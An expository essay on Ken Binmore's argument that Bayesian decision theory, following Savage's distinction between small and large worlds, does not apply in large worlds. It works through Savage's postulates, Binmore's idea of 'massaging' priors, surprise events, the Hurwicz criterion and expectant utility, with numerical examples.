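# Ken Binmore's case against Bayesian decision theory in large worlds

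## What Savage wrote about small worlds in 1954

Ken Binmore is a British economist and game theorist who argues that his profession misuses Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. The theory comes from *The Foundations of Statistics*, which the American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage published in 1954. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) writes that Savage meant the theory only for "small worlds", and that the Bayesians who now apply it everywhere have dropped a restriction Savage thought essential.

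Savage (1917–1971) trained as a pure mathematician and turned to statistics in 1944, when he joined the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Savage, Leonard Jimmie* (2008), he drew mainly on three earlier bodies of work. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities for gambles whose probabilities are given, Bruno de Finetti had built a theory of subjective probability, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a way to derive utilities and probabilities together. Savage wanted to reform statistics. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), he hoped to rebuild the usual statistical methods on his new foundation and admitted that he had failed, while economists adopted the foundation as their definition of rationality.

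### States, acts and consequences

Savage introduced his framework with an example about an omelette. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he has to decide what to do with a sixth egg that lies beside it. The two *states* are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. A *consequence* is what he ends up with, and an *act* is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Sono (園, 1993) discusses the example and the pages around it in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語worldについて(1)*, a Japanese commentary on the word "world" in Savage's book.

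| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

If the man's probability that the egg is good is 0.9, using the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Using the saucer has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing the egg away has one of 7.1, so he should use the bowl. If his probability is 0.8, the expected utilities are 8, 8.6 and 7.2, so he should use the saucer.

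Savage began with preferences among acts, rather than assuming that people already have such numbers in their heads, and laid down seven postulates for those preferences. The first is that a person can rank all acts without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Critics most often attack the second, the sure-thing principle. Suppose two tickets each pay £10 if it rains tomorrow. If it stays dry, the first gives a theatre seat and the second a meal. Someone who prefers the first ticket should still prefer it if the rainy-day payment on both rises to £50, because the two tickets still pay the same if it rains.

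The other postulates are more technical. A person's ranking of consequences must not depend on which event occurs, and the event he would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. He must prefer at least one consequence to another. He must also be able to divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. The last postulate extends the sure-thing idea to acts with infinitely many consequences.

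The requirement about unlikely events turns a ranking into numbers. If a person regards a coin as fair, ten tosses give 1,024 sequences that he considers equally likely. If he would rather stake a prize on rain than on any 614 of them, but would rather stake it on any 615 of them than on rain, his probability for rain lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.6. More tosses can make this range as narrow as one likes. Savage's theorem is that a person whose preferences obey all seven postulates chooses as if he were maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event and with utilities that are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The probabilities are personal, so two people can both satisfy the postulates and disagree about the probability of rain.

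Savage's theory handles evidence through conditional probability. The probability of E given F is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of F, and Bayes' rule follows from this definition. Binmore illustrates it with a fair die. If E is a roll of three or less and F is an odd roll, two of the six faces satisfy both and three are odd, so the probability of E given F is (2/6)/(3/6) = 2/3. Anyone can check this by recording many rolls and striking out the even ones. A one-off event has no such record, so Savage needed another argument. He defined preferences "given F" as preferences between acts that have the same consequences whenever F does not occur. The sure-thing principle makes these preferences well defined. On this account, the preferences a person holds before he learns anything already include his response to F.

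### The two proverbs

Savage himself pointed out that the omelette table is simple because it omits a good deal. If the man does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, he wrote, there are four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. A ruined breakfast might also force new decisions. Several longer acts must then replace "break into bowl", such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, having toast or taking the family to a restaurant.

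Each repair makes the model larger. Savage had already written on page 9 that "in principle no harm is done by taking the larger of two worlds", and he noted the temptation to use the whole history of the universe as the world once and for all. His main objection at that point was that such a world is hopelessly vague. He added that modest worlds tailored to the problem are often simpler to work with.

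On page 16 Savage used a proverb to illustrate each of the two attitudes. "Look before you leap" stands for planning everything in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for leaving decisions until they arise. He found some truth in both. One should look, so far as looking does not take too much time or money, but there are "innumerable bridges one cannot afford to cross" unless one happens to reach them.

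He then took the first proverb to its logical extreme. A person would have to envisage every conceivable policy for the rest of his life, in the smallest detail and in the light of a vast number of unknown states, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is "not even remotely resembled by human possibility", not because the person might come to regret his choice. He thought we cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess in accordance with the principle after cutting the states and acts down to the narrowest reasonable limits.

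The rules of chess are complete and nothing unforeseen can happen on the board, yet nobody can work through all the lines of play. Savage's choice of example therefore implies that a world can be too large for his purposes even if one could in principle list everything in it. This is slightly at odds with Binmore's remark that a game counts as a small world in Savage's sense almost by definition.

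Savage used the second adjective in the next paragraph, which continues onto page 17, calling the "Look before you leap" principle "preposterous if carried to extremes". He had used "utterly ridiculous" to describe something different, deciding now on one policy for a whole life. Binmore treats both phrases as a verdict on using the theory outside a small world. That is an inference, though a small one, because the theory is Savage's formal version of looking before leaping.

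Later in the sentence that contains "preposterous", Savage said the principle was nonetheless "the proper subject of our further discussion". For him, crossing a bridge when one comes to it means "artificially confining attention to so small a world" that one can look before leaping inside it. The small world thus lets him keep the first proverb while granting the second.

Savage was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and suspected that the selection might be "a matter of judgment and experience" for which no sharp general principles exist. He took some comfort in knowing that everybody has practice at it and that people largely agree in their results. His son, Sam Savage, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, describes a small world as one in which a person could list all the bridges he might meet, with their chances. That is a reasonable paraphrase, but Savage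 himself gave no such test.

Savage adds on page 17 that, given the principle, acts and decisions are timeless. The person decides once, and his decision provides for every contingency. Someone who is said to wait and learn from an observation before choosing is carrying out a plan that already contains a response to each possible observation.

### Small worlds inside the grand world

Savage returned to the problem in section 5.5, which Sono (園, 2000) works through paragraph by paragraph in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*. Savage described the idea behind the whole book as an "extreme idealization" in which a person makes a single decision, how to live. The states that bear on it make up the *grand world*. He called the idea highly unrealistic and proposed to use it "tongue in cheek", but he also thought that any claim to realism for his theory depended on it, and that some everyday decisions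 had to reproduce the grand decision in miniature.

Savage's example is a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Each of these consequences is a set of uncertain prospects, though Jones treats it as a certain enjoyment. The convertible is more fragile, and is worth buying only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. If illness in the family is about to cause a financial emergency, he should buy neither car. If he fears heavy inflation, almost any durable good is better than cash.

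Suppose Jones holds a lottery ticket that may win him one of several cars. A small-world state records which prize goes with which ticket but leaves out holidays and illness. It therefore covers many grand-world states, so Savage defines it as an *event* of the grand world. A small-world consequence, such as winning the convertible, leads to different final results in different grand-world states, so he defines it as a grand-world *act*.

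Savage then asked when the simplified model can stand in for the full one. He called a small world a "pseudo-microcosm" if preferences within it satisfy all seven postulates. He called it a "microcosm" if it also gives each event the same probability as the grand world does, and each prize a utility equal to its expected utility in the grand world. He found, to his mild surprise, that a pseudo-microcosm always meets the utility condition but may not meet the probability condition.

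Savage showed this with a calculation on the unit square, but two cases are enough to see how it happens. Let A be the event that Jones gets his holiday, with a grand-world probability of 1/2. The convertible is worth 2 to him if A occurs and 1 if it does not, and no prize is worth 0. The postulates require infinitely many states, so let the small world also contain a long run of coin tosses unrelated to the holiday.

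A ticket that pays the convertible if A occurs is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1. One that pays it if A fails is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. A ticket that pays it on some coin result of probability *q* is worth *q* × 1.5, because the car is worth 1.5 on average. Jones is indifferent between this and the ticket on A when *q* × 1.5 = 1, so his bets reveal a probability for A of

(1/2 × 2) / (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) = 2/3.

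His preferences are consistent, and the theorem gives a unique probability. That probability is wrong because it reflects the extra value of having the car on holiday as well as his opinion about whether the holiday will happen.

The figure of 2/3 leads to correct choices as long as the convertible is the only prize, because 2/3 × 1.5 gives 1, which is what the ticket on A is worth. But a person who trusted it would overpay for a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs in a currency whose value does not depend on the holiday, since that ticket is worth 1/2. Adding such a prize to the small world would also expose the error, because Jones would be indifferent between betting it on A and betting it against A, yet would still prefer to bet the car on A. This violates the postulate that likelihood comparisons must not depend on the prize.

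The general test is whether the difference in value between two prizes stays the same, on average, whichever small-world event occurs. The example fails this test because the car beats no prize by 1.5 overall but by 2 given A. Savage was unhappy with the test because he saw no way to apply it without taking the grand world "much too seriously". Two prizes of constant value would settle the matter, but identifying a prize as constant requires already knowing its worth in every grand-world state, a difficulty he credited to a conversation with Francesco Brambilla. He felt sure of some cases, though he could not formally explain why. For example, the numbers on tickets drawn from a drum affect a person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so a car is worth the same whichever number comes up. He thought the chance of being misled by a false microcosm was remote, but he called the lack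 of a usable criterion "to say the least, ground for caution".

### What Savage left open

Savage never supplied the criterion. In the preface to the second edition (June 1971), he judged that the first part of the book, which contains both discussions of small worlds, would need no radical revision. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) proposed that people construct small worlds as frameworks for judgement instead of finding them ready-made. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy with a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be good.

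It is also unclear how widely Savage expected the method to apply. In *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, a lecture to mathematicians in Edinburgh, Savage (1958) hoped that an economic theory of decision would be "a valuable guide for the whole problem of inference". He explicitly included pure science, though he allowed that this outlook might not be the last word. He would probably not have said this if he thought his theory suited only lotteries and omelettes. The hope is compatible with what he wrote in 1954 if scientists can usually reduce their problems to small worlds, but he did not show that they can.

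Savage also did not say what a person should do when no adequate small world is available. In Section 5.5 he discusses models that leave out detail, and he compares them with a grand world whose states and probabilities are already specified. Jones does not know whether his family will fall ill, but illness is on his list of possibilities. Savage did not explain how to handle a contingency that is missing from the list.

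## Binmore's argument from 2006 to 2009

Binmore built his case on a problem Savage left open, that of contingencies nobody has listed. He presented it in a 2006 lecture in Marseilles, published as *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007). He used Savage's two proverbs to define small and large worlds. A world is small if one can always look before one leaps, and large if it has some bridges that one cannot cross in advance. He concluded that a general account of rational decision under uncertainty has to go beyond Bayesian decision theory.

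In his book *Rational Decisions*, published two years later in 2009, Binmore asked what Bayesian decision theory is, when it is rational to use it, and what to do when it is not. He called the doctrine that using it is always rational "Bayesianism", and pointed out that if this doctrine were true, David Hume would have been wrong to say that nobody can justify scientific induction on rational grounds. Binmore placed macroeconomics and high finance firmly among the large worlds. His 2017 paper restates the argument more compactly and sets out several of the steps most clearly.

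### Why be consistent?

Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but they don't require her opinions to be accurate. Binmore gives the example of Alice, who bets at roulette believing it is her lucky day. Her probabilities differ from the wheel's frequencies, which she may even know, but she satisfies every axiom as long as her bets are consistent with one another.

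Consistency therefore needs a defence of its own. The usual one is that an inconsistent person is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens. But this assumes that she must take one side or the other of every bet, and Binmore doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by such a rule. He also points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap. Physicists would like a single consistent theory, but in the meantime they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. They are weighing consistency against accuracy, which Savage's axioms give no way to do.

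The example is good evidence that scientists do not treat consistency as an overriding aim. It is weaker as an argument about choice, since a physicist who had to bet on an experiment in the region of overlap would still need one set of odds. In the second edition of his book, Savage (1972) declined to analyse why and when people want to be consistent and remarked only that they often do. He reported that noticing a cycle in his preferences made him uncomfortable, much as a logical contradiction would, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of those preferences.

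### Three kinds of probability

Binmore thinks Bayesians overlook the gap between consistency and accuracy because they use the word "probability" for three different things. An *objective* probability is a long-run frequency, such as how often a die shows six. A *subjective* probability is a number that an observer can infer from someone's bets if those bets are consistent, and it may rest on little or no data. A *logical* probability is the degree of belief that the available evidence warrants, and it would be the same for everybody. A full theory of logical probability would give the probability that there is life elsewhere in the universe, or that cabbages will sell for a given price next week. Nobody has such a theory, and Binmore doubts that one is possible if it has to express every rational belief as a probability.

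Binmore argues that Bayesians derive subjective probabilities from Savage's axioms and then treat them as logical probabilities. Savage's theorem implies that a consistent investor acts as if she had a probability for a market crash, but not that she ought to have that probability. Binmore finds the same mistake in the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires a person's degrees of belief to match objective chances where these exist. If degrees of belief are only subjective, the roulette player is a counterexample to the principle.

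This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the axioms single out one rational prior. It does not apply to Savage, who called theories of logical probability "necessary" views and conjectured that nobody could construct one. He tentatively held that personal probability was the only kind science needs. Binmore is also wrong to call Savage's theory merely descriptive. Savage said only the normative interpretation was directly relevant to him, and that its main use was to police his own decisions. A Bayesian can take the same position and claim only consistency, but she then has no account of accuracy.

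Bayesians usually answer the question of accuracy by citing theorems that posteriors approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Binmore replies that the theorems assume a finite state space and a prior that gives every state some probability. Even then, the speed of convergence depends on the prior, and in a large world there may be no true distribution to approach. Savage himself said at a London meeting in July 1959, recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), that the convergence is not uniform, so a wide range of opinions can remain open even after weighty evidence.

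### The prior as an end product

Binmore argues that consistency is still useful for testing gut feelings. Gut feelings are better when they draw on more evidence, so Alice should imagine every course that future evidence might take and ask what she would believe at the end of each. Her answers will probably conflict, so she revises the ones she is least confident in until they all agree. Binmore calls this process *massaging*.

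Suppose Alice is wondering whether a new supplier is reliable and will soon see whether the first delivery arrives on time. Her snap judgements are that the supplier is reliable with probability 0.75 and that the delivery will be on time with probability 0.6. She thinks that a punctual delivery would leave her 0.8 sure of the supplier and a late one 0.3 sure. These numbers do not fit together, because

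0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6,

and not 0.75. The axioms tell her to change something but not what. If she trusts her imagined reactions, she can lower the 0.75 to 0.6. If she would rather keep the 0.75, she can raise the chance of a punctual delivery to 0.9, or alter the reactions.

Say Alice lowers her probability of a punctual delivery to 0.6. Her probability that the supplier is reliable and the delivery punctual is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When the delivery arrives on time, Bayes' rule gives 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, the figure she had already settled on. Binmore calls the rule a book-keeping tool because the prior stores all of Alice's massaged posteriors, so she does not have to remember them one by one. Bayesianism, as he describes it, works in the opposite direction, taking a prior as given and deducing the posteriors from it.

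The two directions describe the same set of numbers mathematically, but they differ in what entitles Alice to rely on those numbers. On Binmore's account, a prior is only as good as the examination behind it, and that examination quickly becomes enormous. Twenty deliveries can produce 1,048,576 different records of punctual and late arrivals. Alice could reduce these to 21 cases by assuming that only the number of late deliveries matters, but she would want to drop that assumption if every late delivery fell on a Friday. In science, Binmore adds, we cannot even guess which state spaces people will later find reasonable, so nobody can complete the examination.

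### Surprise events

Once Alice has finished massaging her judgments, nothing she learns can give her a reason to depart from Bayes' rule. But if she hasn't finished, she has had to ration her attention, a point on which Binmore follows the economist Herbert Simon. She will presumably have studied the likely events closely and the barely possible ones hardly at all. When one of the neglected events occurs, she would be foolish not to reconsider her judgments.

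Rethinking one's beliefs can conflict with Bayes' rule. If events E and F both lie inside an event B, then when Alice learns B, the rule divides the probabilities of E and F by the same number, the probability of B. So if E was more likely than F before, it still is afterwards. Binmore argues that in a large world it could be rational for her to reverse this order.

An engineer investigating a breakdown might assign probability 0.5 to the pump being the cause, 0.3 to the valve and 0.2 to the sensor. If a test then shows that the pump works, Bayes' rule gives the valve 0.6 and the sensor 0.4. But because she had been fairly sure the pump was at fault, she had never worked through the rest of the circuit diagram. She does so now and sees that a broken valve would have set off an alarm, which has stayed silent. She decides that the sensor is the more likely cause. She reached this conclusion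 by thinking through the diagram, since the test showed only that the pump works.

A defender of Bayes' rule can say that the engineer has corrected an initial mistake. Binmore would agree if her world were small, but he argues that in a large world no amount of effort removes every such gap. He says that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light might not simply add. His economic example is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. The argument succeeds against the claim that rational learning is always Bayesian updating. However, Binmore does not specify what the engineer's new probabilities should be, remarking only that after a moment of insight "anything might happen".

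Savage had faced a version of this problem in 1959. The statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data, because someone with more imagination may always think of another. Savage agreed, but said one can complete the list by adding "something else". His example in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* is the melting point of californium. A question about its melting point leaves out the possibility that californium turns straight to vapour, or softens gradually like glass. A chemist can still calculate probabilities for the melting point, assuming there is one. Barnard asked what probability a penny has of landing heads given "something else". Savage conceded that such probabilities are likely to be vague, but thought the approach workable if one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable.

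This lets the chemist carry on while nothing surprising happens. It helps her much less after a surprise, when she has to divide the probability of "something else" among hypotheses she has only just thought of. Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues similarly argue in *Ambiguity Aversion, Modern Bayesianism and Small Worlds* that a prior formed before anyone conceived of a hypothesis contains no probability for it, and that adding one later requires changing the probabilities already assigned to everything else.

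### Priors from ignorance

Some Bayesians avoid massaging by imagining that Alice chose her prior at a time when she knew nothing. The game theorist John Harsanyi held that rational people in complete ignorance would all adopt the same prior. That prior might come from Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives two events equal probability when there is no reason to think either more likely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed maximising entropy, which means choosing the most evenly spread distribution that fits what one knows.

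Rules of this kind depend on how Alice lists the possible outcomes. If she is about to draw a ball, the principle gives red a probability of 1/2 when she lists the outcomes as "red" and "not red", but 1/3 when she lists them as red, black and white. Binmore asks how she can be certain of the state space when she supposedly knows nothing about how likely the states are. He also observes that an ignorance prior discards exactly the information that massaging would use.

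Binmore does not object to Bayesian statisticians who defend a prior by showing that similar priors have worked well in similar problems. He treats that track record as an imperfect substitute for massaging. He also exempts all uses of Bayesian decision theory in game theory from his criticism, since he counts games as small worlds.

### Which worlds are large?

The exemption for games is hard to reconcile with the Marseilles lecture. Bloch (2007), in a *Comment* on the lecture, described it as part of a continuing effort to "debayes" game theory. In a second comment, Le Lec and Leroux (2007) read Binmore as denying that Bayesianism could be a general foundation for game theory. *Decisions in games*, an article on the Bayesian foundations of game theory, also expresses doubt that Savage's axioms can justify Bayesianism in games. Perhaps Binmore objects to deriving the solution of a game from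 the players' priors, but not to players who maximise expected utility once the theorist has specified the game, although his 2017 exemption is worded more broadly than that.

Chess is a harder case because Savage considered it beyond the reach of his theory, and it is also large by Binmore's 2007 definition. Binmore notes that game theory cannot assume players make every calculation instantly and effortlessly. The exemption is safe for games small enough to analyse completely, but he gives no good reason to extend it to larger ones.

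Bloch complained that Savage's distinction between small and large worlds is hardly formal or precise, although he agreed that Bayesian methods are inadequate in large ones. Binmore conceded part of this in 2016, when he wrote that it is unclear how complex or surprising a world must be before Savage would have stopped calling it small. Koundouri and colleagues offer a more precise test. A world is small if it contains few hypotheses and the person frames them in a language that does not change. Chess fails only the first condition, while a science that invents new concepts fails both. Binmore's term "large world" covers both cases, though more computing power would help only with the number of hypotheses.

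Le Lec and Leroux also found ambiguities in Binmore's critique. They argued that if he is right about Bayesianism, his doubts may also apply to rationality in general. Binmore asks why beliefs should be consistent. The same question applies to preferences, but he keeps much of the orthodox theory of preference.

### Binmore's reading of Savage

Binmore presents his argument as a return to Savage, but this claim is weaker than the argument itself. Savage applied the phrase "utterly ridiculous" to planning a whole life at once, which nobody can do. He did not say that the theory would give bad advice to someone who could.

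Binmore holds that Bayesian decision theory does not apply when people cannot plan for every contingency in advance, whereas Savage would reduce the problem to a smaller one and apply the theory to that. Savage restricted how people should use the theory but did not exclude any subject from it. An economist who maximises expected utility within a small model of a financial market is doing roughly what he recommended, provided she used sound judgement in choosing the model.

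Savage's other remarks support this interpretation. He thought it was meaningful, and important for science, to say that France was very unlikely to become a monarchy within a decade. In his 1959 lecture, as Savage and colleagues printed it, he said that in principle "the solution of every decision problem is simply to maximize expected income" under one's current subjective probability. He rejected the idea that economics and pure science need different kinds of statistical theory. In the same lecture, he warned that simple models seldom represent our opinions fully and that it is very dangerous to take them literally, but this advice about using models does not exclude whole fields from Bayesian decision theory.

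The massaging story comes only partly from Savage. He did expect people who detect an inconsistency in their opinions to remove it. In his example, someone considers all 32 results of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks four or five heads more likely than heads on the first two tosses. The first opinion implies a probability of 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two tosses, so one of the opinions has to go. Savage said that the theory does not determine which. He added that in practice we give up opinions we feel "unsure" of in favor of those we feel "sure" of, and that he knew of no way to make these words less vague. Binmore also cites Savage's meeting in Paris with the economist Maurice Allais, where Savage revised his answers to a set of hypothetical gambles after learning that they violated his axioms.

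In these cases Savage is correcting opinions and preferences that a person holds now. The idea of repeating snap judgements and corrections until they produce a prior comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's summary of Savage's views in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, which Binmore quotes. Luce and Raiffa only assume that the process ends. Binmore adds that Alice should begin with her imagined posteriors and that she finishes with a state space she will never have to revise. He labels this account as his own reading. He goes too far when he says that Savage's word "ridiculous" refers to this process, because the page where Savage uses it does not mention posteriors or gut feelings.

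Others did discuss something very like massaging in Savage's presence. At the 1959 meeting, the statistician I. J. Good considered an experiment on extrasensory perception that might run to an enormous number of trials. A prior that seems reasonable for a thousand trials could commit the experimenter to conclusions she would reject after vastly more, so in theory she must imagine all the possible results before settling on a prior. Good added that if a wildly improbable result occurred, she might begin to doubt her original judgements. Christopher Winsten then suggested inferring a person's prior from the evidence that would lead her to find two hypotheses equally credible. Savage replied that for someone who takes consistency very seriously it is "equally legitimate to argue in either direction". He therefore accepted reasoning from posteriors to priors, as Binmore proposes, but did not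 prefer it to the usual direction.

### The argument without Savage's authority

Most of Binmore's case does not depend on what Savage meant. Savage's axioms do not require beliefs to be accurate on any reading, and he agreed that nobody can examine every contingency in advance. The example of the engineer's change of mind and the objection to ignorance priors would be just as strong if Savage had never mentioned small worlds.

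Binmore can no longer claim that modern Bayesians have broken a rule laid down by their founder. Nor can he infer that the theory does not apply to a world just because that world is large, since Savage's method of isolating a small world remains available. To rule out that method in finance or macroeconomics, Binmore has to show that the small models people use there leave out things that matter. The events of 2007–2008 are evidence that some of them did, but not that every such model fails. Even Savage's omelette table leaves out the possibility of going to a restaurant, so an omission alone does not show that a model fails.

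## Binmore's decision rules for large worlds, 2009 to 2017

Alice still has to choose when her world is too large for her to adjust her judgements to fit one prior. Binmore proposed how she could choose in chapter 9 of *Rational Decisions*, and he changed much of his proposal in later papers.

### Complete ignorance

Binmore starts from the extreme case, in which Alice can list the states but has no idea how likely any of them is. The mathematician John Milnor had worked out which decision rules satisfy which axioms in this situation. His study, Milnor (1951), *Games Against Nature*, is the source of Binmore's axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, lists the ones Binmore treats as indispensable:

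- Alice can rank all her options without going round in a cycle.
- Her ranking does not change if she swaps the results of two states.
- If one option is better than another in every state, she prefers it.
- Adding a third option does not change her ranking of the first two.
- Splitting a state into two duplicates, which give the same results whatever she chooses, makes no difference.

The axiom about splitting rules out Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, because under that principle the way Alice lists the states can change her probabilities and reverse her choice. Suppose option A is worth 8 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, while B is worth 1 and 7. If the two states are equally likely, A averages 5 and B averages 4. But if Alice divides "dry" into "dry and windy" and "dry and calm" and treats all three states as equally likely, A averages 4 and B averages 5. Binmore asks why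 someone completely ignorant should count the duplicates as separate and equally likely states.

The Hurwicz criterion, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, avoids this problem. It values an option at (1−α) times its worst result plus α times its best, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that Alice picks. With α = 1/2, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4, no matter how many kinds of dry weather she lists. Setting α = 0 gives the maximin rule, which ranks options only by their worst results.

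Binmore also considers minimax regret, which he describes as Savage's own candidate for large worlds. Under this rule, Alice looks at how far each option could fall short of the best one available and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Binmore calls it a non-starter because the shortfalls depend on what else is on offer, so adding a third option can reverse her ranking of the first two.

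People are seldom completely ignorant, so the book extends the criterion to partly known probabilities. Suppose Alice knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. The expected utility of A then lies between 3.2 and 5.6, and that of B between 3.4 and 5.8. Averaging the extremes gives 4.4 for A and 4.6 for B, so she should now choose B. Economists call this rule α-maximin. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) write in *How much ambiguity aversion?* that the version Binmore defends in the book is multiplicative, but that it would be indistinguishable from the ordinary one in their experiment.

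Binmore then applies the idea to games. A player who uses a mixed strategy chooses an action with a randomising device, such as a coin. In a *muddled strategy* the device's outcomes have only upper and lower probabilities. For example, a penalty taker's device might send the ball left with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, against a goalkeeper who saves every shot if he dives to the correct side. With α = 1/2 the goalkeeper values a dive to the left at 0.45 and one to the right at 0.55, as if the kicker had tossed a coin with a known 0.45 probability of left. With α = 1/4 both values are lower, at 0.375 and 0.475. In a game this simple, muddling therefore makes a difference only if α is not 1/2, and Binmore later argued that α must be 1/2.

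### After a surprise event

*A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (Binmore 2015, printed in *Theory and Decision* in 2016) deals with a more specific situation, in which Alice has built a small world where Bayesian decision theory has worked well. Then a surprise event, which Bayes' rule cannot handle, makes her notice things she had ignored. She can now describe new events, but she has no probabilities for them yet. Binmore calls the old events *measured* and the new ones *unmeasured*. All of Alice's information is in the probabilities of the measured events.

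For any event E, let p be the probability of the largest measured event inside E, and P the probability of the smallest measured event that contains E. These are its lower and upper probabilities. Binmore applies the Hurwicz criterion to them and gives E the value

π(E) = (1−α)p + αP.

If E is itself measured, p and P are equal and π(E) is an ordinary probability.

His example is a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table in Monte Carlo. At first people bet only on low numbers (1 to 18) or high ones (19 to 36), and she comes to give each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even. The Martian now distinguishes four cells: odd-low, even-low, odd-high and even-high. The only measured event inside odd-low is the empty event, and the smallest measured event containing odd-low is low, so p = 0 and P = 1/2. The other three cells have the same p and P. With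 α = 1/2, each cell gets a value of 1/4, and odd, for which p = 0 and P = 1, gets 1/2.

These values add up like probabilities, which Binmore says is unusual. But if the Martian learns to tell all 36 numbers apart, each number still has p = 0 and P = 1/2, so each still gets 1/4, and the 36 values sum to 9. Even then, at α = 1/2, the values of an event and its opposite always sum to 1.

The same method works for the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Red is measured, with a probability of 1/3. White has p = 0 and P = 2/3, so a bet on white is worth 1/3 at α = 1/2, the same as a bet on red, but 1/6 at α = 1/4. Theorists often use a value of α below 1/2 to represent ambiguity aversion.

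### Why Binmore sets α at one half

His main argument concerns tickets that depend partly on coins. Suppose Alice tosses two fair coins before someone draws a ball from the urn. She wins if the ball is white and the first coin lands heads, or if the ball is not white and the second coin lands heads. Whichever ball is drawn, her win depends on one toss of a fair coin. Binmore therefore requires her to value the ticket at 1/2, like a plain bet on heads.

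Two heads win for certain and two tails lose for certain. If only the first coin lands heads, she needs a white ball, and if only the second does, she needs a ball of another colour. Each of the four results of the coins has a probability of 1/4, so her lower probability of winning is 1/4 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3. The upper one is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2/3. The ticket is worth (1−α)/3 + 2α/3, which equals 1/2 only if α = 1/2. (The printed proof overlooks the case of two heads and would give limits of 1/6 and 5/6 here, but the midpoint is the same.)

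The requirement does not show that ambiguity aversion is irrational, though it is hard to dispute. Under α-maximin, the rule from the 2009 book, every possible probability of a white ball gives Alice's ticket a chance of exactly 1/2. The best and worst cases are the same, so any α gives the right answer. The argument rules out other values of α only for someone who derives lower and upper probabilities from measured events, as Binmore does in the later paper.

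### Expectant utility

So far π applies only to bets with two possible results, the best prize (utility 1) and the worst (utility 0). For bets with other prizes, Binmore replaces expected utility with *expectant utility*, a name he chose to suggest a stopgap. He assumes a version of the sure-thing principle and that the value of a prize does not depend on which event delivers it.

The formula he derives treats a prize worth x as a ticket with an independent chance x of the best prize. Alice goes through every combination of winning and losing tickets, takes π of the event on which a ticket wins, and averages the results. For example, suppose that one of three events must occur and she knows nothing else about them. Each event, and each pair of events, has p = 0 and P = 1, so its value is 1/2. If the prizes are worth x, y and z, the gamble is worth

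½xyz + ½[1 − (1−x)(1−y)(1−z)].

Prizes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.5. Raising the middle prize to 0.8 gives 0.527, whereas α-maximin gives 0.5 in both cases.

To get this far, Binmore has to drop a postulate that most theories take for granted, that Alice may merge two events if they bring the same prize. Suppose either of the first two events above brings a prize worth 1/2, and the third brings the worst prize. If Alice merges the first two, the gamble is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If she keeps them apart, it is worth 0.375. Binmore proves that if merging never changed a gamble's value, and some prize lay strictly between the best and the worst, π would have to be additive and the theory would reduce to expected utility.

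Binmore defends dropping the postulate by pointing out that after a surprise Alice is also less sure what her prizes are worth. She may see the merged and unmerged versions as two rough descriptions of a class of gambles, and have reason to treat them differently. But he keeps the postulate for gambles with only the best and worst prizes, mainly because otherwise π could not summarise her attitude to uncertainty.

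Binmore also wants expectant utility to agree with expected utility on the old, measured events, which gives him another argument for α = 1/2. If the Martian gets a prize worth x when the number is low, the two low cells give the bet a value of x²/2 + αx(1−x). This equals the expected utility, x/2, for every prize only if α = 1/2. But the agreement depends on low having been split in two. If she splits it into three cells, the bet for a prize worth 0.9 is valued at 0.432 instead of 0.45, and no choice of α corrects this for every prize. She could use expected utility for bets on old events and expectant utility for the rest, but she would then need two theories.

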